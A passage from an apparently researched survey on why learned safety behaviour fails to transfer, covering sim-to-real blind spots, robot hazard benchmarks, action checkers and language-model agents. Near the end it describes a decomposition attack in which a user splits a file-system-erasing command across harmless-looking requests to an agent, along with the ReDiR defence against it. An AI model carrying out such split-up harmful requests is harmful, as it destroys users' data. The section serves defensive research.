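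Image classifiers have the same weakness, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A standard detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the training data separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. It failed because the network had learned no features that distinguish dogs from cats. In another test, a Bayesian classifier became worse at detecting new classes as its training data grew, because its uncertainty about its weights shrank.

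### What a safe label is worth

Someone who can see the ambulance therefore has to supply the missing information. The agent records each of the overseer's judgements under the simulator state the agent saw, so the labels for one state can conflict. One "unacceptable" label is enough to meet the definition, which requires only one bad case, but no number of acceptable labels can rule out a bad case. If one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, the chance of meeting 500 such vehicles without an ambulance among them is 61%. That chance falls below 5% only after about 3,000 vehicles.

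Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare several kinds of feedback:

- **Corrections.** The agent acts, and the overseer interrupts when it is about to do something unacceptable. Silence counts as approval.
- **Demonstrations.** The overseer acts, and the agent compares each action with the one it would have taken. A mismatch counts as "unacceptable", although both actions may be fine.
- **Reviewed demonstrations.** The overseer also goes through the mismatches and says which of the agent's actions really were unacceptable.
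- **Random states.** The overseer gives labels for states drawn at random. This is a baseline for comparison, since people do not normally supervise in this way.

To combine conflicting labels, the researchers use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which dates from 1979. The algorithm starts with a guess about which states are blind spots. From that guess it estimates α, the share of states that are blind spots, and how often safe states and blind spots receive each label. It then uses the estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. When the overseer judges the agent's actions directly, a safe state can never receive an "unacceptable" label, so the researchers build that fact in. After n acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones, the probability that a state is a blind spot is then

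$$P = \frac{\alpha\, q^n}{\alpha\, q^n + (1-\alpha)}$$

where q is the chance that a label given in a blind spot is "acceptable". With α = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the probability falls from 10% to 1.2% after ten labels and to 0.13% after twenty.

But the algorithm estimates one q for all blind spots. Suppose most blind spots produce a bad case one time in five, but the ambulance state produces one only one time in 1,000. After twenty acceptable labels, the correct probability that the ambulance state is a blind spot is still 9.8%. The algorithm's estimate is about 75 times too low, and the error is largest for the rarest hazards.

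The last step extends the labels to states that nobody has judged. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns to predict blind spots from the features the agent has. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could score well by labeling every state safe, so the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples during training. They then set the alarm threshold so that the share of predicted blind spots on held-out data matches the estimated share. In the target task, the agent asks the overseer what to do in every state that scores above the threshold and follows its old policy elsewhere.

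### Falling fruit and copper pipes

The researchers tested the method on two simple video games, each with a source version for training and a changed target version. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen, and in the source task it earns more the closer it is to a falling fruit. In the target task, some fruits on the right half of the screen are bad, and the agent should move away from them. It loses 100 points if it is directly underneath one. The agent can see where a fruit is but not what kind it is.

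In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. It earns 10 points for each pipe it passes, loses 10 for a crash, and gets a small bonus for flying high. The target task has steel and copper pipes, which look the same to the agent. Copper pipes near the ground cause heavy wind, so the bird should approach them low, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high there.

The overseer was a program with access to the best policy for the target task. A strict version accepted only the best action, and a lenient one rejected only actions much worse than the best. The table gives the results for the lenient overseer. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of blind spots found, and a perfect score is 1.

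| Feedback | Catcher F1, labelled states | Catcher F1, new states | FlappyBird reward | Steps on which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct judgement | 0.825 | 0.700 | | |
| Random states, comparison of actions | 0.837 | 0.833 | | |
| Corrections | 0.636 | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.209 | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.084 | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |
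| Never asking | | | −316 | 0% |
| Always asking | | | 12.7 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, though it asked on only 14% of steps. It still scored 138 points less than the agent that always asked, a shortfall larger than the penalty for one high pass over a copper pipe.

The kind of supervision mattered less under the strict overseer. Corrections and both kinds of demonstration scored between 0.45 and 0.49 in Catcher, while labels from random states scored above 0.99. The learning method was the same, so the gap comes from which states the labels cover.

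### Why a good demonstrator can hide the danger

An expert Catcher player moves away from a bad fruit early, so the demonstrations contain few states close to one. The agent would have moved towards the fruit instead, but while the fruit is still far off, that move is poor and not yet dangerous.

Without a review, the agent counts that mismatch as "unacceptable". It asks for help, the overseer tells it to move away, and it never gets near the fruit. In a review, the lenient overseer correctly marks the step as acceptable. The agent then takes that step and the next without asking, until it reaches states for which it has no labels. The same thing happened in FlappyBird. The early states, where the demonstrator flew low, passed the review as safe, so the agent flew high without asking and did worse than an agent that never asked. The review made the labels more accurate, but it also removed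 the false alarms that had kept the agent out of danger.

Corrections avoid much of this problem because the agent's own policy chooses the states. But a careful overseer interrupts before the agent reaches the worst states, so the agent has no labels for runs that start close to a bad fruit. This is why plain demonstrations, despite their much lower F1, led to a higher reward than corrections in Catcher.

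*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) narrows this gap by having the agent estimate which states it would have reached without the interruption and extend the "unacceptable" label to those states. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent continue making mistakes uncorrected, which would be unsafe outside a game.

The same paper also reports results with a less skilful demonstrator, which picks at random among acceptable actions. Its demonstrations covered more varied behaviour, and in Catcher the share of states that the Dawid–Skene step labelled correctly rose from 48% to 93%. But the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10 because the algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were. This made the alarm threshold too high, so the agent asked for help on 15% of steps instead of 29%. Combining labels from both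 demonstrators worked better than using the less skilful one alone. The expert provided a third of the labels, which were used to estimate the share of blind spots, and the less skilful demonstrator provided the rest, which were used to locate them.

All these overseers were programs that answered instantly. The researchers point out that people react late, and that an agent may link a late correction to the wrong action.

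### Hazards that come with a visible sign

The method assumes that blind spots coincide with something the agent can observe. Ambulances, for example, tend to be large and white. Both games satisfy this assumption by design. Bad fruits fall only on the right half of the screen, and the agent observes each fruit's position. The dangerous copper pipes are close to the ground, and the agent observes each pipe's height.

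If bad fruits could fall anywhere, every state in which the agent moves under a fruit would be a blind spot. A perfect blind-spot model would flag them all, and the agent would have to ask about every fruit. On the road, an agent with a perfect model would ask about 1,000 large white vehicles for each ambulance. With the penalties assumed earlier, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for a question is less than 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for a needless stop. Raising the alarm threshold would avoid these questions, but the agent would then miss the ambulance.

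Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) built a version of the driving example in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*. Their simulator is a three-lane highway with cars and trucks but no ambulances. The car has inputs for the nearest ambulance in each lane but learns to ignore them, because they never matter in the simulator. A simulated human driver, who makes mistakes near trucks, then gives demonstrations on roads that have ambulances but no trucks.

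The method looks for inputs that help predict the human's actions but that the car ignores. Where such an input is active and the human and car would act differently, it marks a blind spot of the car. On the road, whichever is less likely to make a mistake takes control. This approach earned almost as much reward as an ideal hand-over rule trained in the target task.

The result depends on the ambulance detector, which was an input from the start. The researchers say that a noisy feature that detects 30% of ambulances would let the car hand over control in those cases, but the car would drive on in the other 70%. The method also does not cover hazards that neither the human nor the car recognizes.

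Unusual input alone does not reliably indicate a blind spot. In the same experiment, the trees were green in the simulator and red in the target task. A version of the method that used every input treated red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control.

A model that has learned about some blind spots may still miss others. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then recognized bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Likewise, a blind-spot model trained on corrections about ambulances might flag fire engines, but nothing in those corrections would teach it to flag a police officer directing traffic on foot.

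### Searching for gaps before deployment

In July 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported that the US road-safety regulator had identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from manufacturers. A feature missing from training is only one possible cause, since a car can recognize a fire engine and still have a poor rule for responding to it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes between errors in a simulator's physics, objects and tasks that training never covered, and measures of success that reward the wrong outcome. Each needs a different remedy, so engineers have to identify the problem before they change anything.

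Corrections reveal a gap in the learned constraints only if the hazard appears while someone is watching. Engineers can instead add hazards on purpose. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) does this with generated video. An image model edits a photograph of the robot's workspace to add a new object. A video model then generates the views from the robot's other cameras and predicts eight seconds of what the cameras would show as the robot acts. People watch the resulting video and score it.

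The researchers checked the system against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. It predicted which policies would do better, but underestimated their success. In one simulated safety test, a person's hand was nearby when the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched the hand. A real robot did the same when the researchers repeated the scene with props.

This kind of search can find hazards that were absent from the robot's training data, because the ideas for scenes come from elsewhere. A language model checked that each scene contained a hazard and that the robot would need both the image and the instruction to act safely. But the search covers only hazards that a person or model proposes and that a camera can show. The generated videos also contain errors, such as objects that appear from nowhere, and they depict contact with small objects poorly.

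*RedVLA* (2026) added hazards to real scenes. Two robot policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on three ordinary pick-and-place tasks. When the researchers put a knife on the target object and cups in the arm's path, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of trials, which could not have been predicted from their ordinary success rate.

A simulator learned from data can also have the same gap that engineers want to find. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 recorded moments of a walking robot, none of them a fall. The simulators predicted ordinary walking accurately. Policies trained inside them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes simulated by the learned model, but in all 80 episodes that used physics instead. An uncertainty penalty alone did not fix the problem.

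Alarms that monitor a robot while it works can catch some of what such searches miss, but they tend to go off late. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested an alarm based on a policy's internal activity on three sets of tasks. It went off a median of 17, 28 and 25 steps after a failure began. A simpler alarm, which went off when an attempt took unusually long, took 49, 148 and 69 steps.

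## Robots facing familiar objects in a dangerous arrangement

A robot can recognize every object in front of it and still miss a danger that comes from how they are arranged. A book and a vase are each safe to pick up, but pulling the book out from under the vase breaks the vase. The car in the last section could not tell an ambulance from a van, but here the camera shows everything the robot needs, and a person looking at the same picture would see the problem.

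In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that robotics has long treated safety as a matter of collisions and excessive force, and that this is too narrow for robots that do many kinds of work. One of their examples is a robot told to clean a kitchen. Its owner expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia but doesn't say so.

### Three versions of each scene

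*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots change their actions when a new layout makes the usual action harmful. Each test has three scenes with the same objects and the same instruction, such as "clear the desk". In the safe scene, removing an object from the desk completes the task. In the hazardous scene, that object supports a heavy one, which falls when the robot removes the support. In the third scene, the heavy object stands beside the support, so the layout has changed but the usual action is harmless.

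The safe scene shows that the robot can do the task. Without this scene, a robot that couldn't move anything would look careful. The third scene is included because robots often perform worse when a scene looks unfamiliar. If unfamiliarity alone caused the accidents, they would happen in both altered scenes.

The researchers ran seven models in a simulator. Five, including OpenVLA, were policies that turn camera images into movements. The other two were world models, which also predict what will happen next. The table gives averages over all seven.

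| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Safe scene: task completed without harm | 85.9% |
| Hazardous scene: harm caused | 83.6% |
| Harmless but altered scene: harm caused | 0.5% |
| Actions that were identical in the safe and hazardous scenes | 86.1% |
| Pairs of runs whose first eight actions were all identical | 92.6% |

The models picked out the right object every time but mostly did what they would have done in the safe layout. The two world models caused harm about as often as the others, so their ability to predict the next state did not make them safer.

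The 0.5% shows that the danger came from the relation between the objects, but not that the robots recognized the third layout as harmless. The researchers had checked beforehand that the usual action was safe there, so a robot that ignored the layout would also have scored close to zero.

On physical robots, three of the policies caused harm in 82.4% of 420 hazardous trials and in 1.2% of trials with altered but harmless scenes. They completed the task in only 59.0% of the safe trials, so harm in the hazardous trials was more common than success in the safe ones. Liu and colleagues present the rearrangement as an attack, but someone can create the same problem by accident, for example by putting a vase down on a book.

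New objects may matter less for safety than new layouts. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) reports that adding an unseen object to a table raised one policy's collision rate only from 2.7% to 3.3%. Rearranging the whole scene made the policy behave less safely, though it could still do the tasks.

Training a robot only on safe examples can make it more dangerous. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four policies only on safe demonstrations, then tested them on matched pairs of safe and dangerous tasks. In one pair, the robot makes the same insertion movement into either a harmless slot or a power socket. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed the dangerous ones more often, because part of their early safety had come from being unable to do the tasks. *HazardArena* therefore also counts runs in which a robot reached the point of near-certain harm but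 then failed, for example by dropping the object.

### Recognizing a danger and acting on it

Liu and colleagues showed ten volunteers 30 of their scenes, together with the instruction, to check that the dangers were visible. The volunteers recognized 96.0% of the hazardous scenes and 95.3% of the safe ones, and the majority classified all 30 correctly.

The comparison with the robots is not quite fair, because the researchers asked the volunteers directly whether the action would cause harm. But models answered that same question with accuracy near chance. They did much better on questions about the layout, such as whether one object supports another. A model could apparently identify that the vase rests on the book and still fail to predict what happens when the book is removed.

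Larger models that plan in words do better at naming hazards, but they often fail to act on the hazards they name. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng et al., 2026) tests models on six kinds of hazard, such as metal in a microwave or a phone in a sink, in simulated kitchens. In one test, each model had to name any hazard. In the other, it had to control a robot and deal with the hazard while doing a chore. Given an image and a written description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 92.5% of the hazards but dealt with only 60.1%. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.2% and 19.7%.

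Even the 92.5% needs a caveat, because Gemini also reported a hazard at 87.1% of the moments when the researchers had not put one there. A robot that stopped for every such warning would get little done. Giving the judge's answer to a second copy of the model helped, but Qwen still dealt with only 32.5% of the hazards.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers hazards that the robot creates or uncovers as it works. For example, a robot may discover that a plate is dirty only when it opens the cabinet. The benchmark's 161 household scenarios contain 388 risks, and its simulator checks each risk before or after the relevant step. Checking only at the end would miss a robot that put an apple on a dirty plate and then wiped the plate.

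GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. It met 81.5% of the conditions, such as turning off the stove, that apply after a risky step, but only 16.7% of those that apply before one. When the prompt listed the exact conditions, GPT-4o met 91.2% of them. Newer agents also struggle to complete tasks safely. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which covers websites and phones as well as robots, found that the best of 13 agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks safely.

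Lu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is noticing risks, while Torres-Fonseca and colleagues emphasize acting on them. The two findings are compatible, because a question about hazards directs a model's attention to them, and nothing does that while the model is carrying out a chore. The prompts that worked so well in IS-Bench also not only named the danger but specified the state the robot had to bring about.

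### A separate model that checks each action

A model can judge a scene better when judging is its only task, so one remedy is to use a separate model for it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on images paired with a proposed action, a label of "safe" or "hazardous" and a sentence about the consequence. This checker receives the current camera image and the robot's next action before the robot takes it. If the checker predicts harm, it blocks the action and the robot has to plan again.

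In simulation, the five policies caused harm in 83.4% of hazardous scenes without the checker and 7.2% with it. Their success rate in safe scenes fell from 87.1% to 82.0% with the checker. On scene templates withheld from the checker's training, the policies caused harm 8.0% of the time.

Those withheld templates still came from the benchmark's seven categories of hazard. For a harder test, the researchers asked GPT-5 to propose new hazards, without showing it the categories or the training data, and kept two. In one, opening a drawer knocks an object down. In the other, a door swings into an object. The researchers trained three policies on safe demonstrations of the two tasks, then froze the policies and the checker.

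The policies caused harm in 101 of 120 episodes (84.2%) without the checker and in 29 (24.2%) with it. Success in the safe versions fell from 63.3% to 55.8% with the checker. The checker therefore prevented most of the harm from two hazards that were new to it, although it missed far more than it did on the withheld templates.

However, these hazards resembled some in the checker's training data. That data already included moving parts that hit nearby objects, as the door does, so Liu and colleagues claim only that the checker transfers to new instances of a task. The data also included objects that fall when the robot removes their support, which is similar to the drawer hazard.

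The published totals combine the two hazards, but they still show the least the checker could have helped with each. Each hazard had 60 episodes per condition. The drawer would have improved least if all 60 unchecked door episodes ended in harm, leaving 41 harmful episodes at the drawer, and all 29 harmful episodes with the checker happened at the drawer. Harmful drawer episodes would then have fallen from 41 to 29. The same calculation holds for the door, so the checker prevented at least 12 harmful episodes out of 60 for each hazard.

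A checker can also reduce harm just by stopping the robot. Liu and colleagues measured task success only in safe scenes, so their figures do not show how often a robot finished safely in a hazardous one. *WAtcher* (2026) reports both harm and task completion for another checker, tested on a real robot arm. In 60 hazardous layouts, harmful runs fell from 43 to 6 and completed tasks rose from 18 to 44. The checker raised false alarms in 3 of 60 layouts without a hazard. The researchers had adapted it with staged hazard scenarios, so its success may not extend to other kinds of danger.

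Using an outside judge to check the robot works only as well as the judge's knowledge allows. Chen and colleagues tried this and found that the robot inherited the judge's blind spots. They also tried training the robot to refuse unsafe tasks, but it relied on surface patterns when the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike.

### Two actions at the same decision point

A checker has to run for as long as the robot works. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, instead try to train caution into the model that plans the robot's actions. Their training data consist of pairs of actions, one safe and one unsafe, for exactly the same situation:

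1. The planner, Qwen3-VL-32B, attempts a household task in the IS-Bench simulator. The benchmark's written safety conditions flag any violation.
2. GPT-4o receives the images, the history and the violated condition. It finds the step responsible and writes a short piece of advice.
3. The simulator goes back to that step, and the planner chooses again with the advice in its prompt.
4. The researchers delete the advice. They keep the original unsafe action and the new safe one, both attached to the same description of the situation.

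In one task, the planner has to clean a dusty electric fan and proposes wiping it with a wet paper towel while the fan is running. The safe alternative is to switch it off first. Both choices can end with a clean fan, so comparing them isolates the decision that affects safety.

The training uses direct preference optimization, a standard method for learning from pairs. For a situation h with a safe action y⁺ and an unsafe action y⁻, it minimizes

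$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\underset{(h,\,y^+,\,y^-)}{\text{mean}}\;\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

where π is the planner in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the safe action becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. It contains one term for each recorded pair. A hazard that produced no pairs has no term, so the planner can improve on it only if lessons from other hazards carry over.

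Lee and colleagues trained a planner on 475 pairs from 78 tasks and tested it on 32 other tasks. Training raised the number of tasks it completed safely from one to nine. A planner trained with the same loss on pairs of whole runs, where the safe and unsafe versions differ in many steps, completed none safely.

Imitating the safe actions alone led to seven safe completions, so most of the gain on these tasks did not depend on the unsafe action in each pair. Deleting the advice from the training prompts mattered more. When the researchers left it in, safe completion with the full method fell from 28.1% to 13.8%, because the planner had learned to rely on advice it would not have in use. They also used the same 32 tasks to choose the best version of each planner, which probably inflates the scores of all the trained ones.

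### What changed in the shifted tests

Lee and colleagues also built two sets of altered tasks. In ObjectShift, they added one object to the scene and kept the goal the same. In TaskShift, they replaced the object named in the instruction with a type of object that no original task had used in that role, so the robot might have to store or clean something different.

The paper's labels for its results are easy to confuse. Its abstract reports a roughly tenfold improvement on an "unseen-object variant", which the introduction gives as 0.048 to 0.469, but the results table lists those figures under TaskShift. In ObjectShift, which adds an object, the improvement was about sevenfold.

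| Test | Safe completion, before and after training | All completions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 32 held-out tasks | 3.1% → 28.1% | 65.6% → 59.4% |
| ObjectShift (an object added) | 5.1% → 35.5% | 89.9% → 81.9% |
| TaskShift (the goal object replaced) | 4.8% → 46.9% | 80.3% → 69.4% |

Oddly, the trained planner did better on both altered sets than on the ordinary held-out tasks. The untrained planner did almost equally badly on all three, so the altered sets were not simply easier. A likelier reason is that the altered tasks overlapped with the training tasks. The researchers made them from the benchmark's original tasks, which include the 78 used for training, so an altered task could share its room, steps and hazard with a training task.

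Neither set tests a new hazard, because both keep the safety conditions of the original tasks. The objects added in ObjectShift include carving knives and power strips, which could be dangerous, but the researchers added no safety conditions for them. A robot that handled a knife carelessly could therefore still count as safe.

### A category of harm with no training pairs

The SafetyALFRED benchmark comes closest to testing a new kind of harm. Lee and colleagues built 367 new training pairs for it and reported results for five of its six categories. Two of those five categories had supplied no training pairs.

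| Hazard | Training pairs | Handled before training | Handled after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 123 | 3.4% | 42.8% |
| Appliance misuse | 100 | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| Unsanitary conditions | 144 | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Falls and trips | 0 | 0% | 7.8% |
| Food spoilage | 0 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

In this benchmark, a fall or trip hazard is a cabinet left open, and a spoilage hazard is a refrigerator left open. The robot can fix both by closing a door. Yet training on three other kinds of hazard raised the planner's score only from 0% to 7.8% for cabinets and did not raise it for refrigerators.

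This looks like strong evidence that learned caution is limited to the hazards used in training, but these two categories may instead have been unusually hard for the planner. To create the pairs, the researchers gave the planner a hint that named the category of hazard, and kept its new action only if it matched the benchmark's correct one. The hints produced no usable pairs for these two categories, so the planner might have done badly on them after any training. In Torres-Fonseca and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 VL 32B named only 16.0% of the fall and trip hazards even with a written description of the scene.

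Results from IS-Bench suggest that lack of ability is not the whole explanation. Its collision and tripping hazards also include cabinets left open, and the training pairs there covered every type of risk in use. The trained planner met 55.2% of the conditions for these hazards. The two benchmarks use different simulators and scoring, so the gap between 55.2% and 7.8% is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the planner can learn to close cabinets when its training includes that hazard.

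"Unseen" can mean very different things. Suppose a robot has learned not to pull a book out from under a vase. A different book and vase would be new instances of familiar objects, and a lamp in place of the vase would be a new object. The rule "do not remove what holds something up" covers all of these cases, but it does not cover putting a plastic bowl in a hot pan, which causes harm in a new way.

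By this standard, the withheld templates in EnvTrap are new instances, and ObjectShift and TaskShift add new objects to old hazards. The drawer and door cases are new arrangements of mechanisms that the checker's training had mostly covered. Only the fall and spoilage cases test a category of harm with no training examples, and their results are by far the weakest.

A cleaner test would first confirm that the robot can carry out the safe action when told to, then leave one whole category out of training. EnvTrap has seven categories, so a checker could be trained on six and tested on the seventh.

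Even then, the hazards would be unseen only in fine-tuning, because a vision-language model's pretraining text already describes hot pans and falling vases. Liu and colleagues tested the same Qwen model without fine-tuning, using a prompt to reason about safety. On two policies that had caused harm at least 80% of the time, the prompted model reduced harm to 20.3%, compared with 7.1% for the fine-tuned checker. General knowledge thus covered many hazards that no one had listed for the checker, but success in safe scenes was only 67.2%, compared with 81.8% with fine-tuning.

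## Language-model agents given tasks and tools outside their safety training

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running a command or filling in a web form. It may receive a kind of task that its developers never considered, whereas a household robot does a limited range of jobs. Developers can train the agent to behave safely on some tasks, but they have to hope that it does so on the rest.

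An agent that behaves safely in training may behave unsafely afterwards because it meets a hazard that training didn't include. It can also behave unsafely on a new task where every hazard is familiar.

### Why a cautious teacher may be harder to copy

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents on some tasks to imitate either a teacher that followed safety requirements or one that ignored them, then tested the agents on other tasks. Both groups learned the training tasks about equally well. On new tasks, the safe teacher's students strayed much further from what their teacher would have done than the other group did from theirs.

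The researchers attribute this to the right behaviour changing more sharply with the task when safety matters. Suppose a small drone has to reach a point 20 metres away. With nothing in between, it flies straight there, and moving the target from 10 centimetres left of centre to 10 centimetres right changes its heading by about half a degree. Now suppose a no-fly strip 8 metres wide lies across the route at the halfway point. The shortest safe route to the first target goes round the left end of the strip, and the shortest to the second goes round the right end, so the same 20-centimetre move changes the initial heading by 44 degrees.

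The Lipschitz constant measures this sharpness. For a rule f that turns a task θ into the right behaviour f(θ), it is the largest possible ratio of the change in behaviour to the change in the task:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{\theta_1 \neq \theta_2} \frac{\lVert f(\theta_1) - f(\theta_2) \rVert}{\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert}$$

The drone's constant is about 3 degrees per metre without the strip, but the drone has no finite constant with the strip, because the ratio keeps growing as the two targets approach the centre line.

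A low Lipschitz constant makes it easier to learn from examples. If a student has mastered a training task at distance d from the new one, the right behaviour on the new task differs from behaviour it already knows by at most Lip(f) × d. If the constant is high, this limit is too loose to be useful. A neural network may also blend the behaviours it learned on neighbouring tasks. If it learned to go left on one and right on another, the blend takes it straight ahead into the strip.

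Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for a simpler problem, which has disturbances but no forbidden regions. The state x of a machine changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t$$

where u is the agent's control signal, w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task is a matrix Q, which sets the cost of each deviation in the state, while a fixed matrix R sets the cost of control effort. For each task, a rule K_unsafe gives the best controller when disturbances are random with an average of zero. Another rule, K_safe, gives the best controller against the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Under three technical conditions,

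$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A \rVert \,\big(2 + 4 \lVert B \rVert^2 \lVert R^{-1} \rVert\big)} \; \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where the double bars give the size of a matrix, and α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extreme values of A, B and R line up.

If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖), where ‖A‖ is the largest share of a deviation that can survive to the next step if the controller does nothing. At ‖A‖ = 0.01, the safe rule's constant is at least about 17 times the ordinary controller's. At 0.25, which the conditions still allow, the factor is 0.67, so the theorem does not guarantee that the safe rule is any sharper. The large factors at small ‖A‖ are less alarming than they may seem, because deviations then die out by themselves. The ordinary controller has little to do in any task, so its constant is close to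 zero, and even a small constant for the safe rule can be many times larger.

In simulations, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe rule, even when the technical conditions did not hold. The theorem does not bound a student's errors directly, so the researchers measured those separately.

### Familiar hazards in new tasks

In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, had to fly to a given position. Its safe teacher either avoided forbidden cubes in the air or prepared for the worst push from a force of limited strength. Another experiment trained an agent to use customer relationship management (CRM) software, in which companies keep customer records. The agent, a small language model called LLaMA-3.2-1B, learned to create and edit records in a simulated browser by imitating GPT-5.2. The safe teacher's instructions included precautions, such as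 warning the user about an invalid email address before continuing. The student saw the task and the web pages but not those instructions, so it had to learn the precautions from the teacher's actions.

The errors in the table measure how far the student's actions are from the teacher's. Their scales differ between the two experiments, so the errors can be compared only within an experiment.

| Agent and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
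|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter, prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Quadcopter, ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer records, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records, ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The quadcopter did badly at new positions under every teacher, but its error was six to eight times as large when the teacher was safe. The customer-records agent copied the careless teacher almost as well on new tasks as on old ones, but its error rose by more than half on new tasks when the teacher was safe.

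A drone can have a high error in these figures without doing anything dangerous, for example by passing a forbidden cube with more room to spare than its teacher did. The researchers chose this measure because safety requirements change how much reward an agent can earn, so comparing rewards would have been misleading.

Training included every hazard in the drone's target task. The forbidden cubes and the force limit stayed the same, and only the destination changed. The researchers' formal definition also requires the agent to know which states it must avoid. Safe behaviour can therefore fail to transfer even when the target task contains no new hazards. In such cases, adding hazards to the training data will sometimes address the wrong problem.

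The disturbance tests are the clearest evidence for this. In the cube tests, the training flights could still have lacked some evidence in practice, because a new destination may take the drone past a cube that none of them came near. That cube would be like the frozen pond behind the office. In the disturbance tests, a limited force can push the drone anywhere, so no area is left unexplored.

An experiment could separate the two causes by training two customer-records agents on the same tasks with the same number of examples. The only hazard in the first agent's examples is invalid email addresses. The second agent's examples also include duplicate names, where saving a new account would overwrite an existing customer's record. Both agents then get a kind of task that neither has done, such as importing a contact list that contains a duplicate name.

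If only the second agent warns the user, the first one failed because its training lacked the hazard. If both overwrite the record, the change of task is enough to cause the failure, provided that the second agent gives the warning on its old tasks and both agents can give it when told to. In that case, more examples of duplicates on the old tasks would help little. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relation between them.

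Their results cover only agents that learn by imitation, and the language model they trained is tiny by 2026 standards. The theory also allows some kinds of caution to transfer easily. Ending a job and telling the user why is much the same action whether the job was deleting files or sending invoices. A rule that prescribes the same action in every task has a Lipschitz constant of zero, although the agent still has to work out when to apply it.

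### A defence that carries over to new tools

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, report successful transfer for their method, ReDiR, which often works by making the agent stop. ReDiR defends against users who split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. In their example, a user asks an agent with command-line access to write a function that returns a delete command, then another that returns the location of the whole file system. Finally, the user asks the agent to run the two outputs together, which would erase everything. An agent that looked only at the last message would see a call to two functions it wrote earlier.

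A model may refuse a harmful task when its aim is clear, and ReDiR relies on this. The researchers first show the model the whole task at once, record a safe action, and check it. They then train an encoder, a network that compresses a conversation with the task scattered across it into a short internal signal. Given this signal and the original conversation, the model should take the same safe action. Training also includes harmless conversations so that the model keeps behaving normally in them. In use, the encoder updates its signal before each action, and the underlying model stays unchanged.

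Across three small open-weight models, ReDiR reduced the share of successful attacks to below 8%, compared with roughly 20% to 34% for the strongest competing defence. The training conversations came from a single domain of tools, but the share stayed below 7% in eight domains that the encoder had never trained on. Harmful tasks also took up to 89% less time because the agent stopped early.

So learned caution transferred very well to new tools. One reason is that the signal does not depend on the format of any particular tool's commands. But the training and test attacks had the same structure, in which a user hides a forbidden aim by spreading it over several messages. In the terms used earlier for household robots, the test attacks were new instances of the same mechanism of harm. ReDiR does not address cases where an honest user's reasonable request has a disastrous side effect.

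The knowledge of what counts as harmful also came from the model itself. ReDiR teaches the model to recognize tasks it would have refused if stated whole, even when they are split into pieces. If the model would carry out a harmful task even when the user stated it openly, the encoder has no safe action to learn from.

These results are compatible with those of Slutzky and colleagues. Their quadcopter had to keep flying to a new place, and how to do that safely depended on the place. In the file-deletion example, ReDiR only has to make the agent stop. Stopping doesn't help honest users who need the job done, and they give agents most of their work.

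### A false tip to the police

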